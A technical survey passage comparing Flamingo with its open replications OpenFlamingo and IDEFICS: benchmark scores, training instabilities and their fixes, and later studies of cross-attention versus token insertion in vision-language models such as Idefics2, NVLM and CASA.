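Gao and colleagues tested the models on seven of Flamingo's image tasks with 0, 4, 8, 16 and 32 shots. They ran every test three times with different random examples. To sum up, they divided each OpenFlamingo score by the score of the corresponding Flamingo model and averaged over the seven tasks $t$ and five shot counts $k$:

$$\text{Share} = \frac{1}{35}\sum_{t}\sum_{k}\frac{s^{\text{OpenFlamingo}}_{t,k}}{s^{\text{Flamingo}}_{t,k}}$$

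By this measure OpenFlamingo-3B reached 85% of Flamingo-3B and OpenFlamingo-9B reached 89% of Flamingo-9B. These averages seem to come from prompts with random examples, although the team's summary chart labels them as using similar examples chosen by the RICES method. The team's tables give 85% and just under 90% with random examples, and about 98% for the 9B model with RICES. The lower figures are also the fairer comparison, because the Flamingo scores come from random examples.

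The next table compares the 9B models. The shares in it are ratios of the published scores.

| Task | Flamingo-9B, 0 shots | OpenFlamingo-9B, 0 shots | Share | Flamingo-9B, 32 shots | OpenFlamingo-9B, 32 shots | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 79.4 | 79.5 | 100% | 106.3 | 99.5 | 94% |
| Flickr30K | 61.5 | 59.5 | 97% | 72.8 | 61.3 | 84% |
| VQAv2 | 51.8 | 52.7 | 102% | 60.4 | 53.3 | 88% |
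| OK-VQA | 44.7 | 37.8 | 85% | 51.0 | 42.4 | 83% |
| TextVQA | 31.8 | 24.2 | 76% | 32.6 | 23.8 | 73% |
| VizWiz | 28.8 | 27.5 | 95% | 44.0 | 44.0 | 100% |
| Hateful Memes | 57.0 | 51.6 | 91% | 63.5 | 53.8 | 85% |
| Average | | | 92% | | | 87% |

The gap at 9B widens with more shots. Flamingo-9B gained 8.6 points on VQAv2 between 0 and 32 shots, while OpenFlamingo-9B gained 0.6. Gao and colleagues think the likely cause is training on sequences with few images. But at 3B, OpenFlamingo's average score relative to Flamingo's hardly changes, from 87% with no shots to 86% with 32, although the team trained the 3B models on the same data. Having few images per sequence therefore can't be the whole explanation, unless it matters more for larger models.

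Averaging ratios also makes the weakest results look better than they are. On Hateful Memes, random guessing scores 50, which is 79% of Flamingo-9B's 63.5. OpenFlamingo-9B scored 3.8 points above chance, 28% of Flamingo-9B's 13.5.

RICES raised OpenFlamingo-9B's 32-shot score on Hateful Memes from 53.8 to 73.6. If similar memes tend to carry the same label, a model can gain a lot on this task by copying the labels of its examples. On Flickr30K, RICES lowered the four-shot score from 65.8 to 52.2. For one test photograph of a white dog with a yellow toy, the examples in the prompt were also captions of dogs with toys, and the model combined pieces of them into a description of a yellow dog with a green squeaky toy in a yard full of leaves.

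On VQAv2's validation questions, OpenFlamingo-9B scored 70.6% on yes/no questions but only 30.5% on questions with numerical answers. Some errors came from the form of the answer. For example, when asked what a sheep was trying to do, the model reached its five-token limit after "it is trying to get". In other cases, it described the main object when the question was about something else.

### The frozen marker tokens

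The 4B models often did worse than the smaller 3B ones, and their scores dropped after four or eight shots. On TextVQA, OpenFlamingo-4B's score fell from 25.9 with four shots to 14.1 with 32.

Gao and colleagues suspected the two marker tokens, one for the place of an image and one for the end of a text chunk. The language models had never seen these tokens, so their vectors start out random, and training should adjust them while all other word vectors stay fixed. For the 4B models, the team used software that splits a model across several GPUs and had trouble updating only two rows of the word vector table, so it left the two vectors at their random values.

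To measure the damage, the team trained two small models on 20 million interleaved sequences. Both use OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters. The two vectors were trainable in one model and kept their random values in the other.

| Task | Marker vectors | 0 shots | 4 shots | 8 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | trained | 46.5 | 58.6 | 61.2 |
| COCO | random, frozen | 41.9 | 54.5 | 57.4 |
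| VQAv2 | trained | 17.6 | 23.2 | 28.7 |
| VQAv2 | random, frozen | 5.5 | 8.4 | 18.8 |

Freezing the markers clearly hurt performance, especially on question answering. But it may not explain why the 4B models got worse with more shots, since the small model with frozen markers improved with every added example, though that test stopped at eight shots. The 4B models also differ from the others in their language model, RedPajama. No run combined RedPajama with trained markers, which would have separated the two causes.

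The choice of language model mattered a great deal in other runs. With the same amount of training data, a model built on OPT-1.3B scored 32.8 on zero-shot VQAv2, while one built on the instruction-tuned MPT-1B, a language model of about the same size, scored 41.9. Further training of the new layers never changed the score that much.

### IDEFICS: parts and data

Hugging Face set out to replicate Flamingo at full size. It started work in March 2023 and released IDEFICS in August, according to the podcast Latent Space. IDEFICS comes in 80 and 9 billion parameter versions, built around LLaMA-65B and LLaMA-7B respectively. Both have a gated block at every fourth layer, which gives the 80B model about 14 billion trainable parameters, compared with about 10 billion in Flamingo-80B. The vision encoder is a 630-million-parameter OpenCLIP model, an open counterpart of CLIP that LAION trained on LAION-2B.

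Hugging Face listed the training sources in the model card:

| Source | Contents | Images | Passes | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OBELICS | web pages with images in place | 353 million | 1 | 73.85% |
| Wikipedia | articles with images in place | 39 million | 3 | 6.15% |
| LAION | image-text pairs | 1.12 billion | 1 | 17.18% |
| PMD | captions from public research datasets | 70 million | 3 | 2.82% |

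Before settling on a mixture, the team trained three 9B models, one on OBELICS alone, one on LAION alone and one on both. The OBELICS model reached the same average score as the LAION model with about a tenth as many images. On question answering, the LAION model first improved and then slowly got worse, even though its loss kept falling. It did slightly better than the OBELICS model on captions, classification and reading text. The model trained on both did best for a given amount of compute.

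In DeepMind's ablation, by contrast, captioning had suffered most without web pages. According to the *OBELICS* paper, Hugging Face packed several image-caption pairs into each training sequence, so even its LAION-only model was trained on sequences of many images and captions. Flamingo-3B without web pages was not, which may explain the different results.

The 80B model trained on 512 Nvidia A100 GPUs for about 28 days, or 344,000 GPU-hours, according to the model card. The paper gives about 14 days for each of the two models. That matches the card's 350 hours for the 9B model but is only half its 672 hours for the 80B model. The longer figure is probably right, since the card's carbon estimate also uses it. Although the replication had a published recipe, experiments before the final runs used another 300,000 A100-hours, about as many as training the 80B model, plus 385,000 hours on older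 V100 GPUs.

### Why training kept failing

The Hugging Face team published its training notes, kept mostly for its own use, as *M4 Training Experiments Logbook and Knowledge Memos*. Sanh (2023) summarised the trouble in a September lecture, *Training an open-access 80 billion parameters vision and language model*. During runs, the loss fell quickly, then very slowly, and then shot up and stayed high.

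The team ruled out data quality and the choice of vision encoder as causes. Larger language models only made training fail sooner. The number format was a clue, since runs diverged in bf16 but not in fp16, another 16-bit format with more significant digits but a smaller range. Activations and gradients, mostly in the lower layers, also grew very large well before the loss rose, which gave the team an early warning.

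Several repairs helped a little, including extra normalisation layers, stronger penalties on large weights and lower learning rates. The one that worked targeted the attention scores. Some of these had become so large that softmax put nearly all the weight on a single feature. For example, a feature that scores 30 points above the others gets a weight of almost exactly one, which leaves softmax with almost no gradient. The team took its solution from a 2023 Google paper on very large vision models and normalised each query $q$ and key $k$ before multiplying them:

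$$\text{score} = \frac{\hat{q}\cdot\hat{k}}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \hat{q} = \gamma_q \odot \frac{q}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d_k}\sum_i q_i^2}}$$

The key is normalized the same way. The trained vector $\gamma_q$ rescales each entry of the normalized query and starts at all ones. At that point $\hat{q}$ and $\hat{k}$ both have length $\sqrt{d_k}$, so the score lies between $-\sqrt{d_k}$ and $\sqrt{d_k}$. In the IDEFICS Resampler $d_k$ is 96, so every score starts between about −9.8 and 9.8, however large the original vectors are. The scales can grow during training, but a single large entry in $q$ can no longer make the score extremely large. IDEFICS uses this normalization in the Resampler and the gated blocks, one of its few departures from Flamingo's architecture.

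A second safeguard was an extra loss term, $10^{-3}\log^2 Z$, where $Z$ is the softmax denominator in next-token prediction. This term keeps the softmax inputs close to zero, where bf16 has smaller rounding errors.

The 80B run still had sudden jumps in the loss. Some went away on their own, while others required a rollback to an earlier saved copy of the model, sometimes with a lower learning rate. Sanh counted 11 rollbacks in 35,000 training steps, but the *OBELICS* paper mentions three restarts, and the two may be counting different things. *Understanding Training Loss Patterns* (Bekman and Foreman, 2024) shows one jump from which the model never fully recovered. Bekman, a member of the IDEFICS core team, writes that a patch of bad data usually causes such jumps, though the batch just before one tends to look normal. Sanh also concluded that more filtering of OBELICS would have been worthwhile,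 even though the team's earlier tests had ruled out data quality as the cause of the general divergence.

Instability also limited the design. Hugging Face had wanted to use EVA-CLIP, a much larger vision encoder, but Latent Space quotes the team as saying that it "ran into training instabilities very quickly". The team went back to the smaller encoder.

The loss also stopped improving after about 15,000 steps, except on image-text pairs, where it still fell very slowly. Sanh attributed this slow decline to the model adapting to the style of captions. Test scores did not improve either. The OpenFlamingo team had reported the same plateau in a different model trained on a different set of web pages. Unfreezing other parts of the model did not help, and the loss settled at a higher level.

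### The scores of IDEFICS

The table shows all results with 32 random examples.

| Task | Flamingo-80B | IDEFICS-80B | Flamingo-9B | IDEFICS-9B | OpenFlamingo-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 113.8 | 116.6 | 106.3 | 98.0 | 99.5 |
| Flickr30K | 75.4 | 81.1 | 72.8 | 64.3 | 61.3 |
| VQAv2 | 67.6 | 65.9 | 60.4 | 57.9 | 53.3 |
| OK-VQA | 57.8 | 57.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 | 42.4 |
| TextVQA | 37.9 | 36.7 | 32.6 | 28.3 | 23.8 |
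| VizWiz | 49.8 | 50.0 | 44.0 | 43.7 | 44.0 |
| Hateful Memes | 70.0 | 52.5 | 63.5 | 49.8 | 53.8 |

Hugging Face claims that IDEFICS-80B matches or beats Flamingo on four of eight tasks: COCO, Flickr30K, OK-VQA and VizWiz. IDEFICS has no 32-shot result on VisDial, one of the other four tasks. With eight shots, it scored 47.9 on VisDial, against 56.4 for Flamingo.

The Hateful Memes result is by far the worst. IDEFICS-80B fell from 60.6 with no shots to 52.5 with 32, while Flamingo-80B rose from 46.4 to 70.0. Alayrac and colleagues averaged over several prompts on classification tasks and Hugging Face did not, which may explain some of the difference. But OpenFlamingo also averaged over prompts and stayed in the low fifties with random examples. Both replications had the meme's text in the prompt but still did worse than the fine-tuned text-only model, which had scored 69.0.

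Three caveats apply to the other scores, and Hugging Face stated the facts behind them in the model card. The first is that PMD includes the COCO caption dataset, so IDEFICS trained on captions in COCO's style, which CIDEr rewards. Flamingo and OpenFlamingo did not train on such a dataset. In *Direct Comparison with Flamingo and OpenFlamingo*, a discussion on the model's page, a user asked whether this also affected VQAv2 and OK-VQA, whose questions are about COCO images. The reply was that some images might overlap but that the questions and answers were very unlikely to appear in the training text. This is a reasonable argument against memorised answers, but it does not exclude a smaller benefit from training on captions of the same kind of photograph. The effect of the COCO captions is hard to see in the 9B model, which trained on the same mixture and scored only 46.0 on COCO with no shots,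 against 79.4 for Flamingo-9B.

IDEFICS, like OpenFlamingo, processed images at 224 × 224 pixels, while Flamingo used 320 × 320, about twice as many pixels. This disadvantage should matter most on TextVQA, where the model has to read small print. Both 9B replications scored clearly lower than Flamingo on that benchmark, but at 80B the gap was only 1.2 points.

The team's selection process favours IDEFICS. The team picked the best training checkpoint by its scores on the validation sets of all eight benchmarks. For the 80B model this was step 37,500 of a planned maximum of 200,000. The team also selected a prompt for each task from several candidates. The VizWiz prompt told the model to answer "unanswerable" where necessary, and many photographs in that dataset do not show what the question asks about. DeepMind had been stricter about both prompts and held-out tasks. These choices could easily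 account for IDEFICS's 0.2-point win on VizWiz.

The comparison with OpenFlamingo-9B is also less conclusive than it looks, because the two models differ in their language models and vision encoders as well as their training data. IDEFICS-9B averages 56.5 over the seven tasks and OpenFlamingo-9B 55.8, using each model's best score over all shot counts for each task. The *OBELICS* paper presents this as a sign that OBELICS is better training data than Multimodal C4. But IDEFICS-9B's largest lead is on OK-VQA, which tests outside knowledge that comes mostly from the language model.

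### IDEFICS-instruct

Base models like Flamingo continue a prompt and do not reliably follow instructions. Hugging Face therefore fine-tuned both IDEFICS models on dialogues and questions about images, unfreezing all the weights, including those of the language model and vision encoder. About 29% of the training mixture was text-only dialogue and 31% came from OBELICS. As in DeepMind's ablation, the ordinary text helps keep the unfrozen language model from forgetting. ChatGPT or GPT-4 helped produce all seven instruction datasets.

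Instruction tuning the larger model took three days on 384 GPUs. With 32 shots, its COCO score rose from 116.6 to 123.2, VQAv2 from 65.9 to 68.8 and Hateful Memes from 52.5 to 54.9, while Flickr30K fell from 81.1 to 78.4. With no shots, its VQAv2 score fell from 60.0 to 37.4, although the 9B model gained 15 points there. Without examples of one-word answers, an instruction-tuned model may reply in a full sentence, which counts as wrong under VQA accuracy, but the 9B result shows that instruction tuning does not always lower zero-shot scores.

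Some of the fine-tuning data came from benchmarks that the team later used for testing, so gains on those tasks may come partly from training on the same datasets. The team knew this and used a separate benchmark, MMBench, to choose the final checkpoints.

### Can two substitutions explain the shortfall?

DeepMind's ablations on Flamingo-3B seem to offer an explanation for OpenFlamingo's 85%. There, CLIP lowered the overall score from 70.7 to 64.9, and LAION-400M lowered it to 66.4. If each substitution removes a fixed share of the score, OpenFlamingo, which made both, should reach

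$$\frac{64.9}{70.7}\times\frac{66.4}{70.7} = 0.918 \times 0.939 \approx 0.86$$

This is very close to 85%, but there are good reasons to think that it is a coincidence.

Multiplying gives a prediction of 86%, but it assumes that the two losses are independent. DeepMind's model with both substitutions did no worse than the one with CLIP alone, so the prediction from that run is 92%.

The calculation also leaves out other changes. OpenFlamingo uses a different language model, and DeepMind's run with a language model trained on public C4 text scored 62.8, or 89% of the baseline. Including this as a third factor lowers the prediction to 77%. OpenFlamingo also replaced the interleaved web pages, left out video and used a different amount of training data. With enough factors to choose from, it is easy to find a combination that gives 85%.

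The pattern across tasks is the strongest evidence against the calculation. The table shows the calculation for the three tasks that both teams measured with four shots, with each entry given as a share of the corresponding Flamingo-3B score.

| Task | With CLIP | With LAION-400M | Predicted for both | OpenFlamingo-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 88% | 92% | 81% | 91% |
| VQAv2 | 96% | 96% | 92% | 86% |
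| OK-VQA | 99% | 98% | 97% | 70% |

The two substitutions should have lowered scores most on captions and hardly at all on questions that need outside knowledge. OpenFlamingo-3B showed the opposite pattern, which is more consistent with a weaker language model. When DeepMind used the C4 language model, the OK-VQA score fell to 82% of the baseline, and VQAv2 scores varied widely when Gao and colleagues changed language models. Sanh reported that IDEFICS's performance also depended on its initial language model.

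IDEFICS-80B also used a CLIP-type encoder and LAION pairs, and its 32-shot scores average 97% of Flamingo's, or 101% without Hateful Memes. These substitutions therefore do not lower scores by a fixed amount at every size. Identifying the cause of OpenFlamingo's shortfall would take runs that change one component at a time at the same scale.

### What kind of replication this was

Both projects tested whether Flamingo's design works when other people build it from other parts, though neither could check DeepMind's own numbers. IDEFICS-80B is good evidence that it does, since a different team using different data came close to Flamingo on most image tasks. A shortfall is harder to interpret, because it could come from the data, the language model, the encoder or a detail missing from the paper. The published description may also not have been enough on its own, since Alayrac and Antoine Miech,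 two of Flamingo's creators, advised the OpenFlamingo team.

Replications differ in how easily others can repeat them. The OpenFlamingo team published its training code, its evaluation code and the ChatGPT-written sequences along with the weights. Hugging Face released the IDEFICS weights, the OBELICS dataset and the code that built the dataset. But in *No instructions in documentation To train a new IDEFICS model from scratch*, a post on Hugging Face's forum, a user reported that the documentation had only a placeholder for a link to the training code, to be added once the code became public.

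Hugging Face describes IDEFICS as "built solely on publicly available data and models". This is true of most of its parts, but LLaMA's licence allowed only non-commercial research, and users had to apply to Meta for access. The layers IDEFICS adds have an MIT licence but are of little use without LLaMA. OpenFlamingo avoided this problem by moving away from LLaMA.

### Models built on the two releases

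Other researchers began to build on OpenFlamingo within weeks of the first release. One group made an assistant called Otter by fine-tuning it on MIMIC-IT, a dataset of instructions about several images or videos, and another made Multimodal-GPT by fine-tuning it on instructions with and without images. Awadalla and Gao reported in June that both projects had started from the first release, a LLaMA-based model trained on a twelfth as much data as the later version. A Stanford-led team made Med-Flamingo by training OpenFlamingo-9B further on images and text from medical publications and textbooks, so that doctors could give it a few worked cases in the prompt.

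Hugging Face published a notebook that fine-tunes the 9B IDEFICS model on a single GPU. It released its next model, the 8-billion-parameter Idefics2, in April 2024 (*Introducing Idefics2*, 2024). Latent Space had expected Idefics2 sooner and listed the discovery of abuse images in LAION-5B among the reasons for the delay.

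## 2024 to 2026: cross-attention compared with token insertion

Hugging Face used gated cross-attention in its 80-billion-parameter replication of Flamingo, but its next model, Idefics2, switched to token insertion, which places the visual tokens in the text sequence. By 2024 most other builders of vision-language models had also chosen insertion, mainly because it is simple and takes little compute to train. Later experiments compared the two designs on the same data, and the results favour insertion less clearly than its popularity suggests.

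### How token insertion works, and why it spread

*Frozen* (2021) inserted two vectors per image, and *BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) inserted 32. BLIP-2's connecting module, the Q-Former, compresses the features of a frozen vision encoder much as the Perceiver Resampler does, and a linear layer converts each output vector to the size of a word embedding. These vectors go in front of the text, and the frozen language model processes them as if they were words, so it needs no new layers or special mask.

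Li and colleagues first train the Q-Former on image-text pairs. It learns to match images with their captions, to judge whether an image and a text belong together, and to write captions. They then connect it to the language model and train it to predict text. Skipping the first step substantially lowered accuracy in answering questions, and with the language model OPT, accuracy kept falling during training. The largest model trained in less than nine days on 16 GPUs, using about a hundredth of the compute for IDEFICS-80B.

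BLIP-2 scored 65.0 on VQAv2 without worked examples, against 56.3 for Flamingo-80B, although the Q-Former has only 188 million parameters and Flamingo's trained parts have 10.2 billion. Much of that lead came from BLIP-2's language model, FlanT5-XXL, which Google had fine-tuned on instructions. With OPT-6.7B, which had no such tuning, BLIP-2 scored 52.6, about the same as Flamingo-9B (51.8), and only 36.4 on OK-VQA, against 44.7 for Flamingo-9B. Adding worked examples to the prompt did not help BLIP-2. Li and colleagues attributed this to their training data, in which every sample had a single image and a single text.

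LLaVA is simpler still. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, connected a frozen CLIP encoder to the language model Vicuna with one trained matrix $W$. If $Z$ is the list of image features, the vectors that enter the text sequence are

$$H = WZ$$

The model does not compress its visual tokens, so a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels becomes 256 of them. Liu and colleagues first trained $W$ alone on 595,000 image-text pairs, then trained $W$ and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers. GPT-4 wrote those examples from captions and object coordinates, without access to the images. The paper mentions gated cross-attention as a possible improvement for later work, but a single matrix let the team try new training data quickly.

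LLaVA-1.5 made the design popular. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports training it on 1.2 million public examples in about a day on eight GPUs. The model replaces the matrix with a small two-layer network and takes images of 336 × 336 pixels, which give 576 tokens. The 13-billion-parameter version scored 61.3 on TextVQA and 80.0 on VQAv2, compared with 30.9 and 60.0 for IDEFICS-80B in the same table.

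These numbers are a poor test of the two designs. LLaVA-1.5 had trained on VQAv2 questions, used larger images, and was instructed to answer in a word or short phrase. The IDEFICS scores are for the base model with no examples in the prompt, and with 32 examples it reached 65.9 on VQAv2. In *NVLM*, Dai, Lee and colleagues (2024) cited this comparison when they complained that nobody had compared the two designs under the same conditions.

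They also listed practical reasons to avoid cross-attention. It adds layers whose size grows with the language model (about 100 billion new parameters for the largest Llama 3), requires the right mask when a prompt has several images, and needs far more training data. *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (Laurençon, Marafioti and colleagues, 2024) listed Qwen-VL, DeepSeek-VL, InternVL and nine others as models that use token insertion. In exchange, these models process longer sequences. Without compression, an image takes up from 576 tokens in DeepSeek-VL to 2,890 in SPHINX-2k.

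### Idefics2: the winner depends on freezing

Hugging Face tested its own switch from cross-attention to token insertion in *What matters when building vision-language models?* (Laurençon, Tronchon and colleagues, 2024). The team built both designs from the same language model (Mistral-7B) and vision encoder (SigLIP-SO400M), and trained each for 6,000 steps on the same amount of data. The score is the average over VQAv2, TextVQA, OK-VQA and COCO with four worked examples.

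| Design | Pretrained parts | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion, 729 tokens per image | frozen | 51.8 |
| Insertion, 64 tokens per image | frozen | 60.3 |
| Cross-attention | frozen | 66.7 |
| Cross-attention | partly trained | 67.3 |
| Insertion | partly trained | 69.5 |

With frozen parts, cross-attention won by 6.4 points. It also had many more weights to train. According to the later Idefics3 paper, the insertion model has 8.3 billion parameters, of which 740 million are new, while the cross-attention model has 10 billion, of which 2.5 billion are new. (The Idefics2 paper gives 2 billion for the second figure, but it also states that about a quarter of that model's parameters were trained, which fits 2.5 billion better.)

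Laurençon and colleagues suspected that the insertion model simply had too little to train, so they tried unfreezing everything. The insertion model's loss then diverged, even with much lower learning rates or when they unfroze the parts one after another. They turned to LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a pretrained matrix $W$ in place and adds the product of two thin trained matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

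If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, and $B$ and $A$ are 16 wide, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of the 16.8 million in $W$. LoRA added 200 million trainable parameters across both pretrained parts and kept training stable. It raised the score by 9.2 points for token insertion and 0.6 for cross-attention. The paper's text gives the first gain as 12.9 points, but no two scores in its table differ by that amount.

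Token insertion finished 2.2 points ahead of cross-attention, but other choices had larger effects. In the cross-attention design, switching the language model from LLaMA-1-7B to Mistral-7B raised the average by 5.1 points, and a better vision encoder raised it by 3.3. Cross-attention usually needs less computation than insertion, but here it needed about 10% more when answering, because both designs compressed every image to 64 tokens and the inserted tokens lengthened the sequence very little. As the Idefics3 paper points out, the study did not test the partly trained models on plain text, which would have shown any forgetting.

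### NVLM: three variants on the same data

Dai and colleagues at Nvidia trained the designs side by side at a much larger scale. All three variants combine Qwen2-72B-Instruct, a language model, with a frozen vision encoder that has six billion parameters. The software cuts a large image into up to six tiles of 448 × 448 pixels and adds a thumbnail. Each tile produces 256 tokens, as does the thumbnail, so an image with six tiles produces 7 × 256 = 1,792 tokens.

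NVLM-D inserts all image tokens into the text sequence. NVLM-X keeps them out of the sequence and connects them to the language model through ten gated cross-attention layers, one for every eight layers of the language model. NVLM-H inserts the thumbnail's tokens into the sequence and uses cross-attention for the tiles. In all three, short text tags identify each tile. The NVLM team first froze the language model and trained only the connecting parts, then trained the language model as well, on a mixture that included plain text.

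| Benchmark | NVLM-D (insertion) | NVLM-X (cross-attention) | NVLM-H (hybrid) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (photographs) | 85.4 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| MMMU, validation set (college-level questions) | 59.7 | 57.4 | 60.2 |
| MathVista (mathematics with figures) | 65.2 | 64.6 | 66.6 |
| TextVQA | 82.1 | 80.2 | 80.3 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 86.0 | 82.9 | 83.3 |
| DocVQA (scanned documents) | 92.6 | 82.9 | 83.1 |
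| OCRBench (reading text, out of 1,000) | 853 | 828 | 831 |

The two designs perform equally well on photographs, but token insertion scores almost ten points higher on scanned documents. The gap is the same for the 34-billion-parameter versions (89.1 against 79.2). Cross-attention was faster to train. On 128 GPUs, the 34B version of NVLM-X (cross-attention) processed 50.6 samples per second, compared with 36.2 for NVLM-H (hybrid) and 28.8 for NVLM-D (token insertion), because the language model processed 1,024 positions per sample in NVLM-X and 2,816 in NVLM-D.

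The data and components were identical, but the training settings differed. In the final stage, Nvidia trained NVLM-D for 40,000 steps of 128 samples each, with a maximum learning rate of 0.000002. It trained NVLM-X for 20,000 steps of 256 samples each, with a maximum rate five times as high. Both models therefore trained on about 5.1 million samples, and NVLM-H on twice as many. Nvidia may well have picked the best settings for each design, but the paper doesn't report runs with the settings swapped, so the settings could explain part of the gap on documents.

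Nvidia left the Perceiver Resampler out of NVLM-X because of an experiment on reading. The team trained a Flamingo-type model with a small language model on 30,000 document samples, long enough that it should have memorised them. The loss stalled at around 0.4 with the Resampler but fell to zero without it. Dai and colleagues think the Resampler scrambles the positions of the image patches, which matter a great deal for a page of text. In the Idefics2 study, by contrast, the same kind of compression had raised the token-insertion model's score by 8.5 points, but three of the study's four benchmarks hardly involve reading.

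Dai and colleagues at Nvidia found that adding the open web-page datasets Multimodal C4 and OBELICS to the first training stage had little effect, even on prompts with worked examples. In DeepMind's ablation of Flamingo, by contrast, removing the web pages hurt performance most. The Nvidia team suggests that the open datasets need better filtering and new captions, but its models also trained on dozens of question-answering datasets, which may have reduced the benefit of adding web pages.

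### CASA: five differences between the designs

Böhle, Royer and colleagues (2025), in *CASA*, from the French research lab Kyutai, asked what exactly separates the two designs. Suppose that a text has an image with visual tokens $y_1, \dots, y_N$ after its $K$-th word, and that the model is processing word $x_T$ further on. Write $\text{Att}(x_T \mid S)$ for attention with the query from $x_T$ and the keys and values from the list $S$. Insertion computes

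$$\text{Att}\big(x_T \mid x_1,\dots,x_K,\ y_1,\dots,y_N,\ x_{K+1},\dots,x_T\big)$$

and cross-attention adds up two separate results:

$$\text{Att}\big(x_T \mid x_1,\dots,x_T\big) + \text{Att}\big(x_T \mid y_1,\dots,y_N\big)$$

Böhle and colleagues split the change from one formula to the other into five steps and built an intermediate model for most of those steps.

Cross-attention layers have their own weights, while token insertion uses the same matrices for words and image vectors. In an intermediate version, each cross-attention layer reuses the matrices of the adjacent self-attention layer, so the model gains no parameters.

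The two designs also normalise attention differently. Under insertion, a single softmax divides a word's attention between the image and the earlier words, and position codes mark where in the text the image stands. Under cross-attention, the weights on the image always add up to one, even for a word like "the" that has little to do with the picture, and the image has no position in the text. The intermediate version adds the words since the latest image to the list of keys and values:

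$$\text{Att}\big(x_T \mid y_1,\dots,y_N,\ x_{K+1},\dots,x_T\big)$$

Adding a cross-attention layer beside every self-attention layer doubles the number of attention layers. Kyutai's more efficient version replaces every second self-attention layer with a cross-attention layer. Replacing all of them would leave the words unable to attend to each other.

In a token-insertion model, image vectors pass through the feed-forward blocks and attend to whatever precedes them, so the language model can refine them layer by layer. In a cross-attention model, every cross-attention layer uses the same vision encoder output. Kyutai tested a cross-attention version that also sends the image vectors through the feed-forward blocks.

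The last difference is that words in an insertion model can attend to every earlier image, while in Kyutai's cross-attention models, as in Flamingo, they can attend only to the latest one. To preserve information about older frames, Kyutai adds at least one "gist token" after each video frame. The token attends to that frame, and later words can attend to the token. In the models converted from Qwen2.5-VL, an existing marker that closes each image serves as the gist token.

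The table gives the speed and memory use of each version. All versions are built on Helium1, Kyutai's two-billion-parameter language model. The streaming test imitates live video captioning, with five words or word pieces per frame.

| Version | Training: text tokens per second | Training: memory (GB) | Streaming: frames per second | Streaming: memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention | 1,817 | 32.9 | 6.8 | 6.1 |
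| With shared weights | 1,845 | 32.0 | 7.7 | 5.7 |
| With recent words among the keys | 1,560 | 33.1 | 5.6 | 6.1 |
| Replacing every second self-attention layer | 1,995 | 29.0 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| With image vectors updated in feed-forward blocks | 1,504 | 57.8 | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| Token insertion | 1,501 | 62.8 | 1.2 | 29.5 |

Token insertion uses more memory in training mainly because it updates the image vectors, and the software has to keep every intermediate result for the backward pass. In streaming, the extra memory comes from the stored history.

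### The KV cache for one image and for 100 frames

Let $T$ be the number of text tokens per frame, $N$ the number of visual tokens per frame and $k$ the number of frames so far. (Böhle and colleagues do not define $k$, but this reading fits their formulas for the two basic designs.) The number of tokens whose keys and values each layer stores in the KV cache is then

$$\text{insertion: } kT + kN \qquad\qquad \text{cross-attention: } kT + N$$

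In Kyutai's setting, a frame of 504 × 504 pixels gives 324 visual tokens, and $T$ is 5.

| Frames | Token insertion | Cross-attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 + 324 = 329 | 5 + 324 = 329 |
| 10 | 50 + 3,240 = 3,290 | 50 + 324 = 374 |
| 100 | 500 + 32,400 = 32,900 | 500 + 324 = 824 |

Cross-attention saves no memory for a single image, but after 100 frames, or 50 seconds of video at two frames per second, insertion stores 40 times as much. The cross-attention model keeps only the latest image. When a new frame arrives, the model replaces the old frame's keys and values in every cross-attention layer. It must compute them separately for each layer because each has its own matrices for turning the encoder's features into keys and values. This work is the same for every frame. In the insertion model, each new frame also attends to all earlier frames, so the work per frame keeps growing.

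The measured memory totals, 6.1 and 29.5 GB, differ only about fivefold because both include the model's weights. Kyutai feeds its captioning model two frames per second, so a system that processes 6.8 frames per second can caption live video with time to spare, while one that processes 1.2 falls further and further behind.

Compressing the inserted tokens only delays the problem. If a Q-Former reduced each frame to 32 tokens, 100 frames would still add up to 3,700 entries. Compression also reduces accuracy where detail matters. In Kyutai's tests, cutting the tokens per image from as many as 1,156 to 32 lowered the average score on documents, charts and infographics from 74.2 to 56.0, but the average on general questions only from 60.6 to 56.9.

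### How much accuracy cross-attention loses

Kyutai trained cross-attention and token-insertion versions of Helium1, a text-only model, on the same public data. In a second experiment, it froze the language model of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a token-insertion model from Alibaba, and trained new cross-attention layers together with the last four blocks of the vision encoder.

| Benchmark | Helium1, insertion | Helium1, cross-attention | Qwen2.5-VL, original | Qwen2.5-VL, converted |
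|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 80.0 | 75.9 | 83.1 | 80.3 |
| DocVQA | 87.2 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 87.0 |
| InfographicVQA | 55.3 | 51.8 | 75.1 | 57.4 |
| OCRBench | 745 | 722 | 796 | 783 |
| TextVQA | 74.4 | 73.8 | 79.6 | 76.3 |
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 59.6 | 58.0 | 60.4 | 61.3 |
| AI2D (science diagrams) | 64.6 | 66.2 | 79.6 | 74.0 |
| GQA (objects and relations) | 54.0 | 54.3 | 61.0 | 59.0 |
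| MME (mixed yes/no questions) | 1,676 | 1,731 | 2,224 | 1,910 |

Böhle and colleagues put the average relative loss from using cross-attention at 1.5% for Helium1 and 6.8% for the converted Qwen model. With Helium1, cross-attention lost 5% on charts and 6% on infographics but came out slightly ahead on three of the nine benchmarks. The converted model's score on InfographicVQA fell by 24%. Without that benchmark, its average loss would be 4.7%.

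Scores dropped slightly more for the more efficient variants. Sharing weights and replacing every second self-attention layer each lowered the DocVQA score to between 84.0 and 84.5. Updating the image vectors in the feed-forward blocks raised the overall average from 54.7 to 56.0 in a smaller test with a frozen vision encoder.

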